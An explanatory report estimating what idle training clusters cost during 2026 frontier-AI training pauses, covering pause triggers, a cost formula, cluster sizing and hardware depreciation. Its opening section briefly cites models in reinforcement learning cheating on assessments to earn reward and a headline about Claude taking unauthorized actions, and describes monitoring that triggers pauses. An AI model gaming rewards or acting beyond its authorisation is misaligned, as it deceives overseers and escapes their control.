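# What It Costs to Leave a Frontier AI Training Cluster Idle During a Pause

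## What a training pause stops and which costs continue

A training pause is a developer's decision to temporarily stop training an AI model, usually because the model or the setting in which it runs may not be safe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each paused some of their training in 2026. Training a frontier model occupies equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and most of the costs of that equipment continue while it sits idle, though they may not all count as costs of the pause.

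A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a training run is one continuous job that adjusts them. Pretraining adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success. Several of the 2026 pauses involved RL, partly because a model in RL may run code or use the internet, and partly because, as Fortune (2026) explained, it can learn to earn its reward in ways the trainers never intended, such as cheating on an assessment. A "frontier" run produces a model at or near the top of the field.

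A frontier training run uses a cluster. The cluster consists of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), servers that hold them along with ordinary processors and memory, a fast network that joins the servers, and a building with power and cooling. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the final training runs of 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. On average, the accelerators made up less than half of the hardware and energy cost (44%), while the rest of the server made up 29%, the network 17% and electricity about 9%. These figures exclude the building and its staff, and the data end in 2023. A halt idles the servers and the network along with the chips, because thousands of accelerators work on one model in step.

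### Pause triggers and the extent of a halt

A pause trigger is a condition on which a developer stops training. The developer may set it in advance or judge it at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a trigger set in advance. Automated monitors watch the model's activity and alert the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's text leaves the pause to people, though Fortune called it automatic.

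Anthropic decided on its own judgement to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better security, and better evidence that the model would behave as intended, before starting pretraining.

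Training pauses vary widely in how much they stop. The narrowest kind stops a single run. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while smaller training and evaluations continued. In a case like that, the accelerators reserved for the run can run any other work that is ready.

Idle capacity is harder to fill when a pause covers a whole class of work, because the obvious substitutes are often similar jobs that the same ban may cover. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it had earlier halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared workloads one at a time, so the capacity came back into use gradually.

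A pause could also stop every job on a cluster. OpenAI's August account describes no such halt, and Fortune (2026) reported at the time that other research and work on customer products continued. Estimating the cost of a fully idle cluster is still useful because it gives the upper limit for the cost of idle capacity.

Anthropic's case doesn't quite match any of these, since a run that has not begun has no half-finished state to save and may have no machines sitting idle for it. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on their later training stages. If so, little or nothing stood idle, but nobody outside the company can tell.

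### Which bills stop

Economists sort costs into categories that help explain a training pause, and a hired van illustrates them. A man moving house hires a van for a month at $60 a day and cannot return it early. He has spent $100 on shelving cut to fit the van, and he spends $20 on fuel each day he drives. The move takes five days of driving, but after the second day his new landlord withholds the keys for two days, and the van sits unused.

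The $100 is a sunk cost because he has already spent it and cannot get it back. The rent is a fixed cost because it stays the same whether or not he drives the van. Fuel is an avoidable cost because he doesn't have to buy it if he leaves the van parked. If a neighbour would have paid $45 a day to borrow the van, leaving it parked also has an opportunity cost of $45 a day. An opportunity cost is the value of the best use he passed up, and it doesn't appear on any bill.

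For a developer that owns its cluster, the purchase price is sunk, so it is a misleading measure of what a pause costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire. They charged only $40 million to the final training run, including electricity, because the machines kept most of their value and remained available for other work. An idle cluster still loses value every day. In their model, hardware depreciates because better hardware arrives, and they ignored breakdowns as a minor factor. The cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money invested in the machines, also accrues daily. Cottier and colleagues' figures leave out interest on loans, so they understate the owner's costs.

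Rent mostly continues as well. Many developers hold cloud capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay for the capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic disclosed commitments of this kind in its S-1, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that they bind the company even if customer demand slows, and a voluntary pause would presumably not excuse it either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential draft, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic may be able to avoid some of the remaining fifth over years, but probably little of it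 over a fortnight.

Electricity is the main cost that falls during a pause, but it makes up only 9% of hardware and energy cost, so even a complete shutdown would save no more than that. Idle machines still draw some power, and the operator may owe minimum charges to its electricity supplier. A pause also mostly postpones the spending, since the run will need the same electricity when it resumes.

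Salaries continue during a pause. Cottier and colleagues examined four models in more detail and estimated that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost. But staff can do other work while training is paused. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that when Anthropic slowed parts of its work, it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. If the company needed that work done anyway, the salaries spent on it were not wasted.

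### In what sense a pause costs anything

A pause lowers the electricity bill and leaves nearly every other bill unchanged. Comparing payments for a paused month with those for a normal one could therefore make the pause appear to have saved money.

One reply is to measure cost per finished model instead of per month. If a run needs 90 days of computing and pauses for 14, it occupies its cluster for 104 days. The developer pays for 14 more days to get the same model, and the price of those days is the cost of the pause. By this measure, the man with the van lost $120, because his move tied up the van for seven days instead of five.

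The other reply is that he hired the van for a month and pays $1,800 either way, so he has lost only the value of whatever else the van could have done. That is $90 if the neighbour wanted it on both days and nothing if nobody did. A developer likewise loses the value of the work the cluster would otherwise have done, whether training or something else.

The two replies give the same figure when a day of capacity is worth what it costs, as it is for a developer that can rent extra days, or sublet spare ones, at the price in its own contract. Otherwise the figures differ, and in 2026 there is evidence of differences in both directions.

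Computing capacity was so scarce in the spring that OpenAI's finance chief said the company was deciding which projects to shelve for lack of it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gave a market price in April of $4.08 for an hour on one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, up from $2.75 two months before. A developer that had locked in the February price and left a chip idle in April would have lost $2.75 per accelerator-hour (one accelerator for one hour) counting the time it had paid for, or $4.08, 48% more, counting the value of the use it gave up. The higher figure may slightly overstate the loss, since spot prices are for small quantities and a developer offering a whole cluster at once might have to accept less.

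Scarce computing capacity raises the cost of leaving a whole cluster idle, but it lowers the cost of pausing one training run, because the chips can soon be used to serve waiting customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's S-1 as describing its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", with customer demand above what the company can supply.

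Late in the year, brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they can use. For such a firm, the count of paid days overstates the loss from a pause. If its servers would have sat idle after the training run anyway, a two-week pause only makes the run end two weeks later, on servers the firm was already paying for.

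### The cost formula

The idle-capital cost of a pause is the cost of capacity and staff that the developer pays for during the pause, less the value of other work they do, plus the cost of restarting. For a pause of T days:

C(T) = T × [(1 − u)(H + E) + iW] + Q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Daily cost of the capacity: loss of value and cost of capital if owned, rent if rented |
| E | Daily electricity and site charges that continue during the pause |
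| u | Recovered share: the fraction of the cluster's daily cost that other useful work makes good |
| W | Daily cost of the staff attached to the run |
| i | Share of that staff with nothing useful to do |
| Q | One-off cost of stopping and restarting, including any lost work |

H and E value the capacity at what the developer pays for it, counted in extra paid days. The recovered share u accounts for alternative uses. It is 0 if the cluster sits idle and 1 if the whole cluster moves to work worth as much as the capacity costs, after allowing for the extra electricity that work uses. There is no term for the paused run's electricity because the developer will buy the same amount later. If the market value of the capacity is well above the contract price, H understates the loss, and the current rental price is a better figure to use.

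In an invented example, for every $100 of H, E is $4, W is $20 and Q is $60, and a quarter of the staff is idle. A 14-day pause then costs $1,586 if the cluster stays idle. The cost drops to $858 with u at 0.5 and to about $276 with u at 0.9, nearly half of it for idle staff and the restart. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule stopped a run for an hour, almost all of the cost would be Q, mostly for work lost since the last checkpoint, the saved copy of the run's state from which training resumes.

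H counts each chip once, at its ownership cost if the developer owns it or its rental price if the developer rents it. Rent already covers the owner's loss of value and cost of capital, along with a profit and often electricity, so adding the ownership cost to the rent would count the same chip twice. Cottier and colleagues priced the models they studied both ways and found that cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average, so the sum would be roughly three times the ownership cost. If the rent includes electricity, E covers only the electricity the developer pays for separately.

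The formula does not include revenue lost through a later release or progress lost relative to competitors, and these losses may well be larger than the costs it does include. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, quotes a warning to investors in the company's S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". New safeguards are also a separate cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and the company will keep paying this after training resumes.

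## How much computing capacity one training run occupies

The daily cost H depends above all on how many accelerators the paused run was using, which developers rarely publish. The spending figures in the news are far larger and cover more than a single run. The most familiar is capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending in a given period on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

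### Capex totals and the $2 billion day

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, by the Financial Times' count, and after their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026. Those plans have changed little since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined guidance at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. By October, Meta had raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft had trimmed its plan because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

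The annual totals work out to about $1.1 billion a day for 2025 and $2 billion a day for 2026. The $2 billion figure greatly overstates the daily cost of any pause in AI training so far.

The total covers four companies, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two rent nearly all their hardware, some of it from these four. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Much of the AI spending pays for buildings. Alphabet said that servers and networking took about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, and data centres the other 35%. Many of the chips are used to serve customers. Google and Meta both own chips and develop frontier models, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, doubts that their frontier labs use even half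 of what the parent companies own.

Timing is a separate problem, because much of a year's capex buys equipment that does not run until later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks one site in Memphis through satellite images and company filings. Its owner SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began clearing land in February 2025 and had the first cluster running by October, but in June 2026 one of the buildings still had only half a roof. Capex for 2026 also leaves out chips bought in 2024 and 2025, although those chips are running now and a pause could idle them. And because a server lasts for years (Alphabet assumes six), dividing its price by 365 charges the full price to the first year. For these reasons, $2 billion is not the daily cost of even the four companies' own equipment.

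### How much one developer has

The capacity that a single developer uses is a better starting point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
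|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate has the best support because the company disclosed the power capacity of its fleet: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the estimate against OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that spending implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in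 this estimate because a rival wrote the memo.

All of these figures are out of date. By August 2026, Colossus 2 alone held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic's entire fleet had eight months earlier. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is $137 million a day, about 7% of the $2 billion, even though it includes the computing OpenAI uses to serve its customers.

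### How much of that goes to research

OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly equally between research and inference (running finished models, mostly for users). Research had a larger share in 2024. The company's reported accounts for 2025 suggest that research may have had slightly more than half. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, and $10.59 billion of its research and development spending went to Microsoft. Research's share would be 59% if the Microsoft payments were all for computing and the cost of revenue was all for inference, though neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

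Anthropic's share filing, the newest evidence, shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and up to another 7% to free access to Claude. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and internal use, up from about half in the first half of 2025. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff running Claude for their work, which a training pause need not stop, so a pause could affect somewhat less than 66%. For all of 2025, figures that Epoch AI took from press reports show Anthropic spending $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference, so training took about 60% of the total.

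A developer that stopped all its research computing would therefore idle roughly half to two thirds of its capacity. None of the 2026 pauses idled nearly that much.

### From research to a single run

Developers use most of their research computing to test ideas in small experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models.

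That was one company in one year, and it may have been a fluke. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each model, they estimated how many arithmetic operations the final run required, worked out how many accelerator-hours that would take, and priced those hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They then compared each company's total with the research computing spending in its accounts, counting that spending from a quarter earlier because developers spend the money before they release the model.

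| Developer | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Without Hailuo, the share is at least 12.2%. The three results agree fairly well, but the two new ones come from companies that spend less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. For older models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that development took 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, which puts the final run at 25% to 83% of the total. This range differs from the three results partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did. Experiments have probably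 also grown as a share of the total.

No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that OpenAI's "GPT-6" would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Any estimate of a current run's size therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

One indirect estimate starts from the 10% share of the year's spending, which reflects both the number of chips and the time they run. If a developer uses 10% of a year's research computing in a single 90-day run, the run occupies about 40% of the research fleet while it lasts. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, with half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents on research, that would be about 350,000. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, counts as 2.53 H100s, so the run would occupy about 140,000 of them. This estimate is probably high, because the 10%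 covered all the models OpenAI released, not only the largest.

The other way to estimate capacity is to start from the number of operations a large run requires. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, on a pretraining run of 10^27 operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. He said in 2025, when the H100 was the standard chip, that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 80,000 GB200s. OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its GPUs for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" given what else it needed them for. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027. GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly trained on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

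The two methods give estimates of 140,000 and 80,000 Blackwell accelerators. Based on these estimates, 100,000 is a reasonable size for a very large run in 2026, though a developer may well train a frontier model on fewer.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to size

These estimates mostly describe pretraining, and RL uses hardware differently. In pretraining, the accelerators process different batches of data for the same step, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin. That requires a fast network, so developers use the chips less efficiently if they spread a run across distant data centres.

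During RL, some accelerators run copies of the model to generate text, much as they would when answering customers. Others, or the same ones at another time, update the parameters. Generating text uses little of a chip's capacity for arithmetic. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed. For RL, their main text and appendix give different ranges, which together span 1% to 20%. If pretraining achieved 25% and RL 10%, an RL run would need two and a half times as many accelerator-hours for the same number of operations. Measuring RL compute in operations can therefore greatly understate how much hardware the run occupies.

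The copies that generate text also have little need to communicate with one another. They periodically receive updated parameters and send back finished attempts, so a developer can in principle place them in a different building or region from the accelerators that update the parameters. The developer can also add or remove copies during the run. Unlike a pretraining run, an RL run therefore has no fixed size, and a pause may idle parts of several sites.

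### The largest sites and what they cost

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks three sites highest in November 2026. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI derives many of its figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also go out of date quickly, since the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

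Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts power to capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of this, and buildings, land and utility works the other $12 billion. The *Methodology* gives no separate figure for the chips. If the proportions that Cottier and colleagues found for hardware up to 2023 still held, the $26 billion would include about $13 billion for accelerators, $8 billion for the rest of the servers and $5 billion for the network. This split is rough because newer servers build more of the networking into the rack.

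On this basis Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. The same rate gives about $39 billion for New Carlisle and $31 billion for Abilene. New Carlisle is probably cheaper than that because it runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's. Epoch AI applies one rate to every kind of hardware and acknowledges that actual costs vary a lot with negotiated prices, local labour and tax relief.

A training run may occupy only part of a site. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. SpaceX's share filing shows that the site grew in blocks: about 110,000 GB200s at first, then 110,000 of the slightly newer GB300s, then at least 220,000 more. The first block is about the size of the run estimated above. It is also one of the best-documented clusters of that size, because the filing gives both its chip count and its power.

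### The reference cluster

The example for the rest of the calculation is a cluster of 100,000 GB200 accelerators that serves one training run. (Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, but chip counts in the industry usually refer to single GPUs, and each GPU counts as one accelerator.)

Each accelerator accounts for 1,833 watts of server power. Switches, storage and other shared equipment add about 14%, bringing the total to 2,090 watts per accelerator, or 209 MW for the cluster. The figure for the first block at Colossus 2 is 4% higher per accelerator, at 239 MW for 110,000 accelerators. For the 209 MW cluster, cooling and electrical losses raise the facility's peak demand to between 250 and 290 MW, depending on the building's efficiency.

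At $26 billion per gigawatt, the 2,090 watts of servers and networking for each accelerator cost about $54,000. This can be rounded down to $50,000, or $5 billion for the cluster, because the rate is not accurate to within 10% and a buyer of 100,000 accelerators can negotiate. Buildings, land and utility works add about $25,000 per accelerator, or $2.5 billion. They are counted separately because they last much longer than chips and because a developer that rents its capacity doesn't buy them.

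| Reference cluster | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 Nvidia GB200s, about 253,000 H100-equivalents |
| IT power | About 210 MW |
| Peak power of the whole facility | 250–290 MW |
| Servers and networking | $50,000 per accelerator, $5 billion in total |
| Buildings, land and utility works | $25,000 per accelerator, $2.5 billion in total |

If training used a quarter of the chips' peak speed, this cluster would complete about 10^27 operations in 90 days, which is the run you described. The cluster is equal to about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and a little over a fifth of Colossus 2 in August 2026. Its purchase price, including buildings, is about 1% of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026.

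The price per accelerator will rise with the next generation. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, will need up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. With 72 accelerators to a rack, that is about $126,000 per accelerator, two and a half times the figure for the reference cluster. A given run would need fewer of them, since each does more work, so the cost of its cluster should rise by less than the price per accelerator, or even fall. But developers have tended to use better chips to train larger models. A run that filled all of Colossus 2 would already occupy more than four times as many accelerators as the reference cluster, and leaving them idle would cost roughly proportionally more.

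## Loss of value and cost of capital on owned accelerators

A developer that bought the reference cluster would have paid about $5 billion for its servers and networking. Its accounts would not show that sum as a cost on the day of purchase. Accounting rules spread the price over the equipment's useful life, the number of years the owner expects to use it, and the part that falls in each period is the accounting depreciation. Most companies use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount for every day of the useful life. If K is the purchase price, S is what the owner expects to sell the equipment for at the end, and n is the useful life in years, then

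daily depreciation = (K − S) / (365 × n)

With K at $5 billion, S at zero and a useful life of five years, the charge is about $2.7 million a day. A three-year life raises it to $4.6 million a day, and a six-year life lowers it to $2.3 million. The choice of useful life alone can therefore double the apparent cost of a pause for the same machines.

### The useful lives that companies choose

Five large owners of AI hardware, including CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, depreciate their hardware over the following periods.

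| Company | Useful life of servers | Daily charge on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.5 years | $2.5 million |
| Alphabet | 6 years | $2.3 million |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | $2.3–2.7 million |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | $2.3–6.8 million |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | $2.3 million |

Most of these useful lives were once shorter. Amazon lengthened the life of its servers from four years to five in January 2022 and to six in January 2024. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which quotes the company's filings, shows that Amazon credited the first change to better hardware, software and data centre design. The two changes lowered its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024. In January 2025, Amazon cut the life of some servers and networking equipment back to five years because AI technology was developing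 faster, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation.

In the same month, Meta instead lengthened the estimated useful life of certain servers and network assets to five and a half years. It had been using four to five years, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). The company's announcement, reproduced in The Fly's *Meta Platforms extends estimated life of certain servers, network assets*, mentions an assessment of useful lives but not its findings. The change raised Meta's 2025 net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. That is about 4% of the $60.5 billion in earnings that Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* gives for the year.

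Microsoft raised the assumed useful life of its servers from four years to six in July 2022. The reasons it gave, quoted by Hudson Labs, were technological advances and software that made its servers run more efficiently. Its accounts for the year to June 2026 give only a range of two to six years and do not say where AI servers fall within it. CoreWeave moved from five years to six in January 2023, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and gave much the same reasons as Amazon. Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex* uses a six-year life for Alphabet's servers to calculate that $108 billion of new ones would add $18 billion a year to the company's costs.

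### The argument over long lives

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that these useful lives were too long. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimated that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data centre companies, would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

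Chris Brightman, an investment manager, makes a similar argument in Fortune (2026). He considers AI hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, yearly depreciation and cost of capital. By that test, he finds that the hardware's useful life is much shorter than the five or six years assumed in company accounts. According to the magazine's summary, he concludes that the hardware is worthless in three years.

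Brightman's test shows whether a chip was a good purchase, but it understates the chip's useful life. Suppose a chip rents for $1 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour to run, while its owner needed to charge $1.80 an hour to recover the purchase price. The chip fails the test, and buying it was a mistake. But the owner has already spent that money, and the chip still earns 70 cents an hour more than it costs to run, so the owner will keep running it and a buyer would pay something for it.

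The companies defend their estimates mostly through the reasons they give in their filings. Cooper offers a fuller defence, although he agrees that investors should question the estimates. A useful life is how long a company plans to keep its equipment, so two companies can choose different lives for the same chip without either being wrong. A company that sells its servers after three years should subtract the expected sale price (S in the formula), which narrows the gap between its yearly charge and that of a company that keeps them for six. A company that picks too long a life has to report the loss to its investors later.

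Amazon took such a loss in late 2024, when it decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early and recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges. Cooper thinks this doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong. Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, reads it as an admission that six years was too long. The newsletter seems closer to right about those servers, since Amazon blamed faster progress in AI both for the early retirements and for the shorter life it adopted in January.

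Cooper argues more convincingly that companies' depreciation is honest than that it is accurate. He accepts that depreciation in the early years may well be too low, and he blames American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose half of the reference cluster's $5 billion went on accelerators that last four years and the other half on equipment that lasts eight. Depreciating the two halves separately would give a charge of $2.6 million a day for the first four years. Depreciating the whole cluster over the average life of six years would give $2.3 million a day, 11% less. A developer could therefore follow the rules in good faith and still understate what it costs to leave a new cluster idle.

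### What older chips have been worth

Economic depreciation is the actual fall in an asset's market value, whatever the accounts show. Cottier and colleagues estimated it from how fast new hardware improves. Computing power per dollar had been growing by about 38% (0.14 orders of magnitude) a year, so they assumed that an existing chip loses about 28% of its remaining value each year. On the reference cluster, that is $1.4 billion in the first year, or $3.8 million a day. By the fifth year, the loss falls to $1.0 million a day, and the cluster is still worth about a fifth of its original price at the end of that year.

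Those figures are averages; hardware actually improves in jumps, when a new generation goes on sale. The 28% may be too low for AI chips, because Cottier and colleagues measured progress in 32-bit arithmetic and noted that chips have made extra gains by switching to less precise number formats.

The prediction has so far been too pessimistic for the H100, which reached customers in late 2022. It implies that a chip is worth 52% of its price after two years and 38% after three. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. On the spot market, where customers rent at short notice, SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $2.82 an hour in March.

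SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI coding tools and image and video generation, and to a sharp increase in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay theirs. It uses the figures to answer analysts who had criticised six-year lives. The company has some commercial interest in the market, since it sells price data and helps AI developers find chips to rent. The 40% rise is also measured from the price's low point in October 2025, so any other starting date would give a smaller increase.

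Prices later in the year are more mixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks cloud companies' posted prices. For chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and its predecessor the A100, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. The mix of chips and sellers in each group changes from month to month, and customers don't always pay the posted price. Still, the figures suggest that a chip's rental price can hold for several years and then fall fairly quickly. The GB200s in the reference cluster are too new for anyone to know when their rental price will fall like this.

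Evidence on resale is much thinner. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found dealers listing single H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Patel and Nishball's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (October 2024) priced a server with eight H100s at about $270,000, or $34,000 per chip including its share of the rest of the server. The second figure includes more than the chip, but the comparison doesn't suggest that prices have collapsed. Spheron rents out chips, so it may not be a neutral source, and a dealer's asking price for one card is weak evidence of what 100,000 used accelerators would sell for.

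If an H100 gained value over the winter of 2025–26, its economic depreciation in those months was negative. Leaving it idle would still have cost the owner five months of rent at rising prices, because the chip would have gained the same value whether it was on or off. In a shortage, the current rental price is the better measure of the loss, and the cost formula allows for its use. Depreciation is more useful as a long-run average of the daily cost of having the chip available.

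Five years looks reasonable as a long-run average. The H100's record is consistent with six, and three would be about right if the sites now under construction led to a glut.

### Whether an idle chip keeps more of its value

An idle chip might lose less value than a busy one, but only because it isn't wearing out. It becomes obsolete just as quickly, because a better accelerator lowers the price of the old one whether or not anyone was using it.

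Wear is probably a small part of the loss, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, but dense, liquid-cooled GB200 racks may fail more often than the older machines they studied.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that constant use ruined 3% of the accelerators each year, with no warranty to replace them, and that idle ones never failed. The accelerators make up about $2.5 billion of the cluster's price, so each idle day would save about $200,000 of hardware, or 7 or 8% of the daily straight-line charge over five years.

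The owner may not benefit even from this saving. If newer chips make the cluster not worth its electricity after six years, it doesn't matter whether the old chips could have run for eight years or ten. Switching hardware off can also cause wear, because the parts cool and then heat up again. For a pause of a few weeks, it is simplest to charge the same depreciation for an idle chip as for a busy one.

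### The cost of capital

At 9% a year, the cost of capital on the $5 billion cluster is $450 million in the first year, or about $1.2 million a day. This cost falls as the cluster loses value. After four years of straight-line depreciation over a five-year life, $1 billion of value is left, and the cost of capital on that is about $250,000 a day.

Depreciation and the cost of capital together come to $4.0 million a day in the first year and $3.0 million in the fifth. A level payment, like the fixed instalment on a mortgage, is easier to use for an estimate that doesn't depend on the cluster's age.

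Suppose a lender puts up the whole price K at a yearly rate r, and the owner repays it in n equal payments of A, one at the end of each year. A payment due in t years is worth A / (1 + r)^t today, because that smaller sum would grow to A by then if someone invested it at the rate r. All the payments together must be worth the amount of the loan:

K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)^2 + … + A/(1 + r)^n

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) gives

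K(1 + r) = A + A/(1 + r) + … + A/(1 + r)^(n−1)

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels every term on the right except the first A and the final A/(1 + r)^n:

K × r = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $5 billion at 9% over five years, the annual cost A is $1.285 billion, or about $3.5 million a day. Across 100,000 accelerators, that is $1.47 per accelerator-hour.

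The $3.5 million a day already includes interest. Of the first year's payment, $450 million is interest and $835 million repays part of the price. By the fifth year, interest falls to $106 million and the repayment rises to $1.18 billion. The five repayments total exactly $5 billion, so they account for depreciation. Adding another $1.2 million a day to the level payment for the cost of capital would count the interest twice and give $4.8 million a day, which is 35% too high.

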